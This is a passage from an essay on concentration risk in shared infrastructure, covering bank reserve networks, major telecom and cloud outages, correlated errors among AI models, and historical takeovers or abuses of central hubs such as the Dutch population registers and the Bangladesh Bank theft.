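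Splitting the hospitals between providers can also do harm. Two hospitals with different providers can exchange records only when both providers are working, so the chance that an outage interrupts their exchange in a given year is about 2%, compared with 1% if they share a provider.

The benefit also depends on the ten providers failing independently. Suppose that half of each provider's 1% risk comes from a program that all ten use. All the hospitals would then stop together in about 0.5% of years, and the average harm would rise from 0.1 to about 0.55, which removes half the benefit of having ten providers.

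Finally, the example assumes that a large provider is no more reliable than a small one. If the large provider can afford better engineers and more spare equipment, and these reduce its risk from 1% to 0.1%, its average harm is 0.1 too.

### American bank reserves after 1863

The National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864 created federally chartered banks and set their reserve requirements. A country bank had to hold reserves equal to 15% of its deposits and the banknotes it had issued, and could keep three-fifths of those reserves at banks in certain cities. Banks in those cities had to hold 25%, and could keep half of that at banks in New York.

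A country bank that owed $100,000 needed $15,000 in reserve. It could keep $6,000 in its vault and deposit $9,000 in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia bank needed a reserve of $2,250 against this deposit and could send $1,125 of that to a New York bank, which had to keep about $281. The cash behind the $15,000 reserve could therefore be as little as $7,406, and the country bank depended on the two other banks for the rest.

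In *Bank Networks and Systemic Risk*, Anderson, Paddrik and Wang (2019) examined how the National Banking Acts changed the connections between banks. They used balance sheets and detailed records of deposits between banks in Pennsylvania in 1862, before the acts, and in 1867, after them. By 1867, these deposits were concentrated in fewer cities, and in fewer banks within those cities. They then modelled how losses would spread from one bank to another in each year's network.

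The concentration helped banks diversify but made contagion more likely when banks in the financial centres suffered large shocks. A city bank that holds deposits from many towns can presumably cover one town's withdrawals with the other towns' deposits, but if it fails, all the towns lose money at once. An American Economic Association article about the study links the acts to a period of "top-down banking panics".

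The deposit records are unusually good evidence of how the network changed, although the Civil War also ended between the two dates. The contagion result comes from a model, so it shows what large shocks would have done to these banks, not what happened in any particular panic.

### Canada and the United States in the 1930s

During the Great Depression, Canada's few large banks survived 1930 to 1933, while thousands of small American banks failed. Having many banks therefore does not necessarily protect a country.

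The American banks were numerous partly because many states prohibited or restricted branches. A small-town bank lent mostly to local farms and shops, so when crop prices fell, many of its borrowers got into financial trouble at the same time. Canadian banks had branches across the country. NBER's *Why Canada Didn't Have a Banking Crisis in 2008* (2011) attributes their robustness to their size and diversification.

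Lending across many regions can help a bank survive a depression. Suppose a bank fails if it loses more than 10% of its loans, and a depression destroys 4% of loans in half of a country's regions and 14% in the other half. If each bank lends in only one region, half the banks fail. One big bank that lends equally in all regions loses 9% of its loans and survives.

In a worse depression, the small banks do better than the big one. Half of them lose 6% and still survive, while the other half lose 16% and fail. The big bank loses 11% and fails. Dividing it into ten banks that each lend across the whole country wouldn't help, because all ten would lose 11%. The number of banks matters less than whether they would have the same losses at the same time.

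Many of the small American banks had made similar loans and kept reserves in the same city banks. The failure of one could also frighten depositors at its neighbours into withdrawing their money. Although ownership was dispersed, the banks were therefore much less independent of one another than their number suggests.

Comparing Canada with the United States can't show that concentration itself kept Canada's banks stable, since the two countries differ in many ways. In *Why didn't Canada have a banking crisis in 2008*, Bordo, Redish and Rockoff (2011) give much of the credit for Canada's stability to tight supervision by a single regulator. In the United States, the fragmented banking system encouraged the growth of other financial firms, such as investment banks and money market funds, under several competing regulators. Having a few large banks may be safe only if someone supervises them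 well.

### AT&T, January 1990

AT&T carried over 70% of American long-distance telephone traffic in 1990, or about 115 million calls a day, according to *All Circuits are Busy Now*. Its network had 114 large computerised switches, each of which could choose from 14 possible routes for a call. Although one company owned the whole network, its physical layout was much more like Baran's grid than a star.

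At about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January, a switch in New York had a minor hardware problem. It stopped taking new calls while it ran a recovery routine, which normally takes four to six seconds (AT&T, 1990). But the messages it sent to other switches triggered a flaw in their software. Those switches stopped briefly too, and when they recovered, their own messages triggered the flaw elsewhere. Sims (1990) reported in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption* that many of the switches were essentially frozen and about half of long-distance calls failed to connect. The breakdown lasted nine hours (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

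The extra routes didn't help because AT&T had loaded the same flawed program into all 114 switches in mid-December, as Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* recounts. The update was meant to make the network more resilient by giving switches faster access to backup signalling links. Engineers eventually stabilised the network by suspending traffic on those links, according to BTW Media.

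The chain reaction stayed within AT&T's network, and analysts told the Los Angeles Times that customers might start using its competitors as backups. Having several telephone companies protected callers better than 14 routes within one company.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers and receives frequent updates over the internet. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than 8 million computers, according to CNA's *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage*, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. IBTimes Australia's *Billions Lost to Server Outages in 2025* puts the damage at $5 billion to $10 billion.

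These computers belonged to thousands of separate organisations, and their ordinary traffic didn't pass through CrowdStrike, so a map of their communications would not have shown it as a hub. CrowdStrike was central because it could change the software on all of them.

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update affected fewer than 1% of all Windows computers. It did so much damage because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks that many other people depended on. CrowdStrike could probably have caught the problem easily by sending the update to a small group of computers first, since affected computers crashed almost immediately.

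### AWS, October 2025

AWS divides its data centres into regions so that a failure in one doesn't spread to the others. In its Northern Virginia region, many of AWS's own services rely on a database called DynamoDB. Programs find the database through DNS, which translates internet names into numerical addresses.

For safety, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updated DynamoDB's directory entries. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) explains how two of them interfered with each other. One copy had fallen behind and replaced a newer list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which was cleaning up outdated lists, then deleted the old list while it was in use. This emptied the directory entry at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October, and programs could no longer make new connections to the database.

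Engineers identified the cause in 50 minutes and restored the entry at 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted about 14½ hours, until 2:20 p.m. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its registrations for many of them. It then tried to register so many at once that the attempts expired before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After engineers fixed the registration problem, a backlog of network settings caused automatic health checks to take working equipment out of service.

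The regional boundaries contained much of the damage. Customers with copies of their databases in other regions could still use them, and rented servers already running in Virginia stayed up. However, for about an hour and a half, customers in every region who used a common type of login couldn't query Redshift, another AWS database service, because it checked those logins in Virginia.

The failure affected over 1,000 companies and led to more than 17 million reports on Downdetector, a website where people report outages, according to IBTimes Australia. Early estimates of direct losses ranged from $38 million to $581 million.

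### Microsoft, November 2026

A failure of Microsoft's online office services in November 2026 lasted even longer. Most of the affected customers couldn't open their email for much of the time between 16:20 UTC on 12 November and 16:10 the next day.

A flaw in the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, caused the outage. The flaw made a server stop responding under heavy load. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft had installed the faulty code in July and extended it worldwide over several weeks. The code caused no visible problems for more than three months. Microsoft's tests had missed the flaw because they used different traffic and less powerful machines.

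Three ordinary events then coincided, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026). Maintenance had reduced capacity, the same gateways had taken on traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams, and North American use was at its daily peak. When servers stopped responding, the system automatically sent their traffic to the remaining servers.

Redistributing traffic works well for small failures and badly for large ones. If servers are running at a fraction $u$ of their capacity and a fraction $f$ of them fail, the survivors have to run at

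$$\frac{u}{1-f}$$

If servers normally run at 70% of capacity and 14% of them go offline, about the share that Microsoft had lost, the others run at 81% and users notice nothing. If 30% go offline, the others are full, and any further failure overloads them. Microsoft's flaw made this worse by lowering the load at which a server stopped. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers in North America were unresponsive, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

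A safeguard that should have contained the failure didn't work, and the redistributed traffic carried the problem to other parts of the world. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller. Smaller zones would limit how far an overload can spread, but each would have less capacity to draw on during an ordinary problem. The Pennsylvania banks faced a similar trade-off when they pooled their reserves in the cities.

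During a global Microsoft outage, British police forces couldn't receive crime reports online and health service staff used paper records, according to LBC's *Microsoft says service fully restored after major global outage*. CNA reports that some trades had to go through by fax. OpenAI and Anthropic have separate models, but their tools for reading users' Microsoft email both returned errors because they relied on the same service. Organisations that ran Microsoft's programs on their own servers were less affected.

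The outage lasted much longer than AWS's but probably did less damage than CrowdStrike's. An insurance analyst quoted by CNA estimated insured losses of $300 million to $500 million, compared with $400 million to $1.5 billion for CrowdStrike's outage. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages, and delayed emails usually do less harm than computers that won't start.

A gradual release would have helped with CrowdStrike's update, but Microsoft's gradual release didn't reveal a flaw that appeared only under an unusual combination of conditions. AT&T's software had been in service for about a month before its flaw caused trouble. Such a flaw may be on every machine by the time it causes trouble.

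Large cloud failures may be getting more common. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a tracker that counts 62 major outages at AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare since January 2020. Of these, 18 happened between January and 10 November 2026, and the other 44 happened over the previous six years, or about seven a year. Better recording of recent outages could explain some of the difference.

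### Whether different AI models make the same errors

An organisation that uses AI models from several companies is protected against an outage at one of them. It is less protected against bad answers if the models tend to make the same mistakes, which could happen because developers train them on similar data.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same developer or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when from different developers. This may partly be because some wrong answers are nearly right, so better models choose them more often. If the pattern continues, models will make fewer errors as they improve, but a larger proportion of those errors will be shared.

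*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always move together. The average was almost the same, at 0.78, after excluding questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data.

A high correlation makes it much less useful to consult several models. If $n$ forecasts have equally large errors that average zero, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average, as a fraction of a single forecast's, is

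$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}$$

Averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 removes only about 15% of the variance. With a correlation of 0.2, it would remove 53%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Some correlation is also unavoidable, because when an event with a true chance of 10% happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The 0.77 figure therefore overstates how much the models share avoidable mistakes. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so newer models may differ.

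Still, both studies suggest that users can get fewer independent opinions than there are AI companies. If several employers screen job applications with different models, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects may well be rejected by the next. People notice an outage within minutes, but they could miss a shared error for a long time because a second model would tend to confirm it.

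## Takeover of a hub by intruders, insiders and later governments

An organisation that collects records or routes traffic in one place also creates a target for others. Someone who takes over the hub may get everything in it at once, and its builders' good intentions don't limit what the new controller can do.

Suppose a country's tax records are worth 100 to a thief, and breaking into an office costs him 20. If one office holds all the records, he gains 80. If ten offices hold a tenth each, every break-in costs him 20 and yields 10, so he has no reason to try. The owner of the single office can probably afford better locks than ten small offices could, and if those locks raise the cost of a break-in above 100, the thief stays away. But better locks don't stop an employee who has the key, or a new government that can order the employee to open the door.

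### The Dutch population registers

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers since 1850, and from 1938 they kept a separate card for each resident. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the Dutch statistics office, wrote that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave" (quoted in Seltzer and Anderson, *The Dark Side of Numbers*, 2001). He expected it to simplify local administration and help social research.

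After Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940, the occupiers first planned to compile a list of Jews from the municipal cards (Tammes, 2009, *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*). J. L. Lentz, the Dutch official in charge of the registers, told them that the cards showed who belonged to a Jewish congregation but not how many Jewish grandparents someone had. Working that out from older records would take years.

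In early 1941 the Germans therefore ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their mayor. About 160,000 people did so, and hardly anyone is known to have refused. Many assumed that officials could easily find the information elsewhere. Lentz designed the procedure, and his office sent 324 of 526 municipalities a list of corrections to make.

Officials then put a "J" and a small clip on the population cards of people the Nazis classed as fully Jewish. The municipalities kept the addresses up to date, and in 1942 they sent new lists to the German agency that organised the deportations. Most Jews received a summons at their registered address, or police came there to fetch them.

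The occupiers therefore had to add the one fact missing from the old registers before they could find the names they wanted. The system they took over was already working, with trained staff and current addresses.

### How much the registers explain

The Germans and their collaborators killed a much larger share of the Jews in the Netherlands than in Belgium or France. These are the estimates that Griffioen and Zeller, in *The Netherlands*, give, and EHRI's *General Introduction Part II* has almost the same percentages:

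| Country | Jewish population | Killed | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 104,000 | 74% |
| Belgium | 66,000 | 25,000 | 38% |
| France | 320,000 | 80,000 | 25% |

Many historians attribute part of the difference to the registers. Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, summarises how the historian J. C. H. Blom emphasised the efficiency of the Dutch bureaucracy, with its nearly complete registration and identity cards that were hard to forge. Seltzer and Anderson also think registration was critical. They point out that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands had a lower death rate than Dutch Jews, and suggest this was because the refugees avoided registering.

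Croes's data don't fit that suggestion well. He and Tammes checked the municipal lists of Jews that still exist against a book of the dead to find out who had survived. Across the country, German Jews were no more likely to survive than Dutch Jews, although Jews of other nationalities were more likely to.

The same data show large differences between municipalities. About 24% of the Jews on Rotterdam's list survived, compared with 35% in The Hague, 46% in Utrecht and 52% in Enschede. Every municipality had registered its Jews in the same way, so registration can't explain these differences. Croes concludes that registration could at most have made persecution easier, while Tammes treats the variation as strong evidence that it didn't help the persecutors.

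That doesn't follow. If every house in a country is made of wood, the wood can't explain why one town loses more houses to fire than another, but it may explain why every town loses so many. Registration could have raised the number of deaths throughout the Netherlands in the same way.

Tammes's comparison of 21 countries and areas is more useful, because some of them had no general registration. In all of those except Denmark and Romania, at least 80% of the Jews were victims, so the killers didn't need lists. In Denmark, more than 90% survived. In much of Eastern Europe, many Jews lived close together and local people were willing to point them out. Lists may have mattered more in the Netherlands, where most Jewish families had lived for centuries and were well integrated.

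In Belgium, the closest comparison, municipalities also registered Jews, only slightly less accurately than in the Netherlands, yet the share of Jews killed was about half as large. The lists alone therefore probably explain little of the gap between the two countries.

Griffioen and Zeller attribute the gap mainly to the German police, who had almost complete control of the deportations from the Netherlands. The police issued tens of thousands of temporary exemptions and withdrew them step by step, which kept many people from hiding. In Belgium, violent raids warned the remaining Jews early. Networks that helped people hide also formed later in the Netherlands than in Belgium, after most of the deportations. Croes thinks historians have underestimated how many Jews hid and how successfully the police hunted them. By his count, the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 of roughly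 28,000 people in hiding, while Griffioen and Zeller put the share caught at about a third.

Still, Tammes himself describes harm that the records did. Amsterdam's police used them to take thousands of Jews from their homes in the evenings. In 1941, 18,886 people had reported being married to a non-Jew, which later became a ground for exemption from deportation. Lentz's office doubted the figure and the Germans ordered a second declaration, which only about 9,500 people had made by late November 1942. Tammes suggests that thousands more might have qualified for exemption without the earlier count.

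Destroying records can be too late or may not be enough. A British air raid burned most of the original registration forms in April 1944, but by then most of the victims were dead and other offices had copies of the information. In Athens, the retreating Italians destroyed their lists of Jews in 1943, and the city's rabbi refused to supply a new list. The Germans then ordered the Jews to register at the synagogue, and deported Jews from the city in March 1944.

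### The American government takes the wires

A later controller can also take over a hub lawfully. During the First World War, the American government took control of the country's telephone and telegraph companies for a year. Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted the post office to own them since well before the war.

*The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how Congress gave Burleson the chance to take control of the wires. In the summer of 1918 he argued that government control would keep secrets from spies and prevent disruption, but Western Union's president told senators he saw no need for it. Congress had ignored an earlier bill for permanent control, so supporters presented this one as a temporary precaution, and President Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. The House approved the bill by 222 votes to 4.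 Wilson signed it on 16 July and used the power six days later, with government control starting on 31 July.

The post office didn't have the staff to run a telephone network, so Burleson ordered the companies' employees to keep working under the same managers. Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, reportedly said on his way to meet Burleson, "They can do what they please with us". But AT&T did well. The government guaranteed its dividend of $8 a share, took on the risk of running the network and authorised installation charges that the company had long wanted.

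Burleson used his new powers mainly to get rid of competition. He told telephone companies to proceed with mergers and approved 34 between competing systems. He also ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one. In 1913 AT&T had promised the government, in the Kingsbury Commitment, to restrict its purchases of competitors. Janson and Yoo argue that the promise had restrained AT&T more than historians usually think, and that Burleson did a lot to restore its monopoly.

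Burleson took control of the undersea cables on 18 November 1918, a week after the fighting ended. In *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a statement from later that month, Burleson (1918) still relied on the resolution Congress had passed in July. He wanted the Commercial Cable Company, part of the Postal Telegraph group, to combine its operations with those of Western Union, its main rival. When Commercial Cable's president refused, Burleson put Western Union's president in charge of the combined cables. The company kept resisting, so in March 1919 he removed its officers and directors from control.

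Private control returned at midnight on 31 July 1919. The law had limited the takeover to the war, and higher charges had made the takeover unpopular. The time limit more or less held, but the stated purpose didn't restrict Burleson much while he was in control. He had openly favoured a single national system for years, and a law about spies and strikes let him begin building one. Some of the companies that had merged stayed together after the takeover ended.

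### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

Intruders may gain a lot by capturing one user's connection to a hub, even without controlling the hub itself. In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank. They used its SWIFT terminal to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 instructions to transfer a total of nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's account there.

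SWIFT's network correctly showed that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's terminal, but this did not show that anyone at the bank had authorised them. The New York bank paid out on five of them, worth $101 million in total. Bangladesh recovered the $20 million sent to Sri Lanka after a bank there noticed a misspelling in the recipient's name. The other $81 million went to accounts in Manila, and much of it disappeared through casinos. The Philippines returned about $15 million later that year.

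The New York bank stopped the other 30 payments, apparently in part by luck. The address of the Manila branch included the word "Jupiter", which also appeared on a sanctions list, so a filter flagged the messages for review. The thieves chose to strike on a Thursday night in Dhaka, just before the Bangladeshi weekend. By the time staff there understood what had happened, the New York office had closed for the weekend too.

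In 2018 American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer with taking part in the theft. SWIFT said that nobody had broken into its core network, and there is no good evidence that anyone had. The thieves could send messages in the name of only one bank, whereas control of SWIFT itself could have let them threaten thousands.

But the thieves exploited the trust that made SWIFT useful. A bank that receives thousands of instructions a day can't telephone every sender, so it acts on messages that arrive through the proper channel. Without a hub, banks would still need some way to recognise each other's messages, and a thief who controlled a bank's computers could probably misuse that too. Distributing the network would limit what someone could take from the centre, but wouldn't by itself protect a careless bank from this kind of theft.

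### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of hackers whom the American government links to China. In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers working for China had broken into several American telecommunications companies. China denies involvement.

The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance. The White House later counted nine affected American companies. In August 2025 the FBI said the wider campaign had affected at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries.

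The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires American carriers to design their networks to allow lawful wiretaps. A foreign intelligence service that learns which numbers are under surveillance may discover which of its agents the FBI suspects. The two agencies didn't say how much of this information the hackers obtained, so outsiders can't judge the damage.

Something similar had happened in Greece in 2004 and 2005, when intruders used wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's exchanges to copy the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister. An exchange that can secretly copy calls for the police can do so for anyone who gains control of the function. Requiring a judge's approval protects people only if the system can't be used without that approval.

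Salt Typhoon didn't need the wiretap systems for some of what it took, because carriers keep call records for billing and other business reasons. Abolishing lawful wiretaps would have removed one valuable target but left those records as another. In December 2024 American officials advised people to use encrypted messaging apps, so that intruders in a carrier's network couldn't read their messages.

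### What an insider can do

Employees who operate a hub don't need to break into it. They have genuine passwords, know which transactions others check, and may have years to act.

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large Indian bank, disclosed a fraud of about $1.8 billion. It said that staff at one branch in Mumbai had issued guarantees for a jeweller's companies without authority or proper collateral. The guarantees were sent over SWIFT from a genuine Punjab National Bank terminal, and overseas branches of other Indian banks relied on them to lend the companies money.

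The bank's SWIFT terminal wasn't connected to its main accounting system, so an employee could send a guarantee to another bank without entering it in the accounts that managers reviewed. According to investigators, this went on for about seven years. It came to light in January 2018, after a deputy manager retired and his successor asked the companies for security they had never had to provide.

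The thieves in Bangladesh had to move the money before anyone noticed, but the staff in Mumbai could allegedly replace guarantees with new ones as they came due, so lenders were paid for a long time. India's central bank later ordered banks to connect SWIFT to their accounting systems, so that senders couldn't easily avoid leaving a record of their messages.

### The National Data Center

In 1965 a committee of American economists led by Richard Ruggles of Yale recommended a federal centre for statistical data. About 20 agencies held data on punch cards and magnetic tape, often in incompatible forms that researchers had trouble combining. Combining the data would let them compare people's earnings with their education, for example, and learn more about which government programmes worked.

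The promoters wanted statistics, not files on individuals. But to combine one agency's record of a person's earnings with another's record of their schooling, the centre would have needed names or numbers showing that both records belonged to the same person. Those names or numbers could also have been used to assemble a file on anyone.

Critics in Congress worried less about Ruggles and his colleagues than about whoever might run the centre later. A House subcommittee under Cornelius Gallagher, a Democrat from New Jersey, held hearings in July 1966. One witness, the engineer Paul Baran, had designed networks to survive an attack. He warned that separate computer systems could also endanger privacy if people connected them, so rejecting a single centre wouldn't remove the danger.

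A hypothetical figure illustrates the critics' concern about the future. If the chance that someone captures and misuses a store of records is 1% a year, the chance that it happens at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Nobody in 1966 could have estimated the real annual chance, but a government that keeps records for a lifetime has to consider many future administrations as well as its own.

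In 1968 the House Government Operations Committee recommended against creating the centre until its planners had worked out how to protect privacy. Congress never funded it, and researchers lost a potentially valuable source of evidence. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies share personal records, though with many exceptions.

### Joining government databases in 2025 and 2026

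On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data with one another. He also told them to seek full access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order's stated aims were to detect fraud, eliminate waste and stop agencies from duplicating work. These are real problems. For example, an agency that can't see another's records may keep paying someone who has died.

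In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to give immigration officials the addresses of people they wanted to deport. The Department of Homeland Security also used Social Security records to expand a system for checking immigration status, so that states could check the citizenship of many registered voters at once.

Opponents objected that people had given the government this information for other purposes. Immigrants who expect the tax authority to pass on their addresses may stop filing returns, which would cost the government revenue. Social Security's citizenship records can be out of date, so a bulk check may wrongly flag someone who has since become a citizen. Giving one official access to more databases also exposes more data to an intruder who obtains that official's password.

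Court rulings have been mixed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Trump set up, to use Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. In November a federal judge suspended the tax authority's sharing of addresses, finding it probably unlawful.

DOGE obtained access to data at the Social Security Administration to look for fraud and waste. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to a court about the team's work there. It said team members had shared data through an outside server that the agency hadn't approved, and that one had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted help analysing state voter rolls. The agency had not found evidence that the group received any Social Security data.

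## How structural risk differs from intent

Some people object to joining up government databases because they distrust the officials now in charge. Others think no official should be able to look up so much about anyone, so replacing the officials wouldn't satisfy them.

People can judge a hub by intent, asking who wants to do harm with it and has the means, or by structure, asking what its arrangement makes possible, likely or easy, whoever is in charge. SWIFT makes it possible to cut off a country's banks with one order. Copying America's international telegrams was easy because the Army needed only three companies to cooperate. An arrangement makes harm likely if it pushes different people towards the same bad decision, for example by rewarding whichever company spends least on safety.

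Both questions concern parts of the same calculation. Suppose that a hub may have several types of controller, from well-meaning to malicious. If $p_i$ is the chance of having a controller of type $i$, and $h_i(s)$ is the average yearly harm under that controller when the system has arrangement $s$, the total risk is

$$R = \sum_i p_i \, h_i(s)$$

Choosing trustworthy people changes the chances $p_i$, while redesigning the system changes the harms $h_i(s)$. Suppose 98% of controllers mean well and each cause 1 unit of harm a year through accidents, while the other 2% are malicious and each cause 100. The risk is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 2.98 units a year. Vetting that halves the chance of a malicious controller reduces the risk to 1.99. A redesign that limits a malicious controller to 20 units of harm reduces it to 1.38 without better vetting. But if the redesign also triples the harm from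 accidents, the risk rises to 3.34, higher than the original 2.98.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Analysts of AI used to divide its risks mainly into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, and so to a careless engineer or a malicious user. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes people's surroundings and incentives. For example, AI might help states track one another's nuclear missiles and submarines. A state that feared losing its ability to retaliate could then feel pressure to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one.

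Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer structure as an additional perspective, not a third category of risk, so an accident can have structural causes. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Other engineers under the same pressure might well have done the same.

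This suggests asking whether the risk would stay about the same if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would, Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend looking at the structure. They compare this to asking why a slope became steep enough for an avalanche rather than what triggered it.

One test of whether a risk is structural is whether it would remain if someone else were in charge, but this is harder to apply to hubs. Replacing one careless manager in a market of a hundred similar companies changes little, while replacing the controller of a hub can change a great deal because that person's decisions affect every user. The structure makes the controller's intentions so important. It therefore helps to apply the test over many years rather than to a single event. A more careful release would have prevented CrowdStrike's outage in July 2024, but the company could still have crashed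 8 million computers with its next mistake.

Structural explanations can also be wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the theory that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced armies to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. They acknowledge that historians dispute this. Hew Strachan, for example, writes in *Pre-war Military Planning (Great Britain)* (1914-1918-online, 2018) that Europe did not go to war "by railway timetable". He thinks the military staffs did have political influence, partly because governments lacked the machinery to manage them.

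### Power that nobody is using

The political scientist J. David Singer proposed in 1958 that a government's perception of a threat equals a rival's estimated capability multiplied by its estimated intent. A rival believed to have no hostile intent is therefore not seen as a threat, however well armed it is. This often matches how people feel. France could destroy London with its nuclear missiles, but hardly anyone in London worries about it.

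The formula is less useful for deciding whether to build a hub. A new government can change its intentions in a day, but moving thousands of banks to another network could take years, so people who wait for signs of hostile intent may start moving too late. Capability can also create intent, because an official who already has a powerful tool may think of uses for which he would never have paid to develop it.

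Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy, was interested in how power works without threats. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished relational power (the ability to make someone do what they otherwise wouldn't) from structural power (the ability to shape the framework in which others make their choices). She looked for structural power in security, production, finance and knowledge.

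SWIFT suspended Iranian banks in 2018 under the threat of American penalties. The threat was relational power, but it worked because of structural power, since the banks that owned SWIFT already needed access to dollars. The bankers who founded SWIFT had wanted faster and cheaper payments, so knowing their intentions would barely help anyone predict how governments would later use it.

Structural risk differs somewhat from Strange's structural power, which somebody holds and can benefit from. A structural failure can happen without benefiting anyone, as when a software flaw stopped AT&T's switches in 1990.

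The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that holding power over someone can be a wrong even if the power is never used. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines domination as the capacity to interfere in someone's choices arbitrarily, meaning without having to consider that person's interests. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never give a cruel order, but the slave still lives at his mercy and has good reason to flatter him and avoid annoying him. A company is in a milder version of this position if it softens its public criticism of its only cloud provider in case the provider reacts badly.

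Pettit's critics, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how probable interference is. They think a slave loses little freedom through a master's power alone if the master would almost certainly never interfere. Pettit answers that on this view people could make themselves freer by flattering whoever has power over them, which seems absurd. He has a good point about flattery, but probability must matter for practical decisions. A town can't spend as much on preventing a one-in-a-million abuse as on preventing a likely one.

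### Good intentions over 30 years

A small yearly risk adds up for a hub, as it would have for the National Data Center's records. If each year carries an independent 2% chance of a controller who abuses the hub, the chance of at least one such year in 30 is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

Users who consider only the coming year may reasonably accept a 2% risk of a bad controller. But if they build their business around the hub, leaving could be very expensive by the time one arrives. Infrastructure can easily last thirty years. SWIFT, for example, has been operating since 1977. Good intentions can stop protecting people much sooner, though, as in the Netherlands, where Germany took over the new population cards after only two years.

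The 2% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that every hub has the same known risk. Suppose instead that half of all hubs have such good safeguards that abuse is impossible, and the other half have a 4% chance of abuse each year. The average is still 2%, but the chance of abuse at a randomly chosen hub within 30 years is now

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - 0.96^{30}\right) \approx 35\%$$

When some hubs are safer than others, a good record is informative. A hub that has gone 30 years without abuse has about a 77% chance of being one of the safe ones, and its risk for the next year is about 0.9%. If every hub had a known risk of 2%, a hub with the same record would still have a 2% risk in year 31.

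Other assumptions may make 45% too low. A more powerful hub can attract more people who want to abuse it, so the annual risk may grow with the hub. A controller can also use the hub to stay in power, which can extend one year of abuse to twenty. The formula gives the chance that any abuse happens and ignores its severity, so it counts one year of abuse, twenty years of abuse and an employee looking up a neighbour's records each as a single case.

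### Britain's position and Britain's plan

Before the First World War, Britain had the world's largest merchant fleet, and its ships carried most of the world's seaborne cargo. Lloyd's of London insured much of this trade. Merchants financed most international trade through bills drawn on London, often when neither the buyer nor the seller was British. The cables that carried commercial news were also British. Much of this position had developed through commerce, although the state was involved in some of the cables.

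The historian Nicholas Lambert argues in *Planning Armageddon* that the Admiralty, the department that ran the navy, planned to use all of this to defeat Germany quickly. According to War on the Rocks, part of the plan was to use legal barriers to stop British firms from assisting any trade that might benefit Germany, and then have the navy catch the merchant ships that still tried to supply it.

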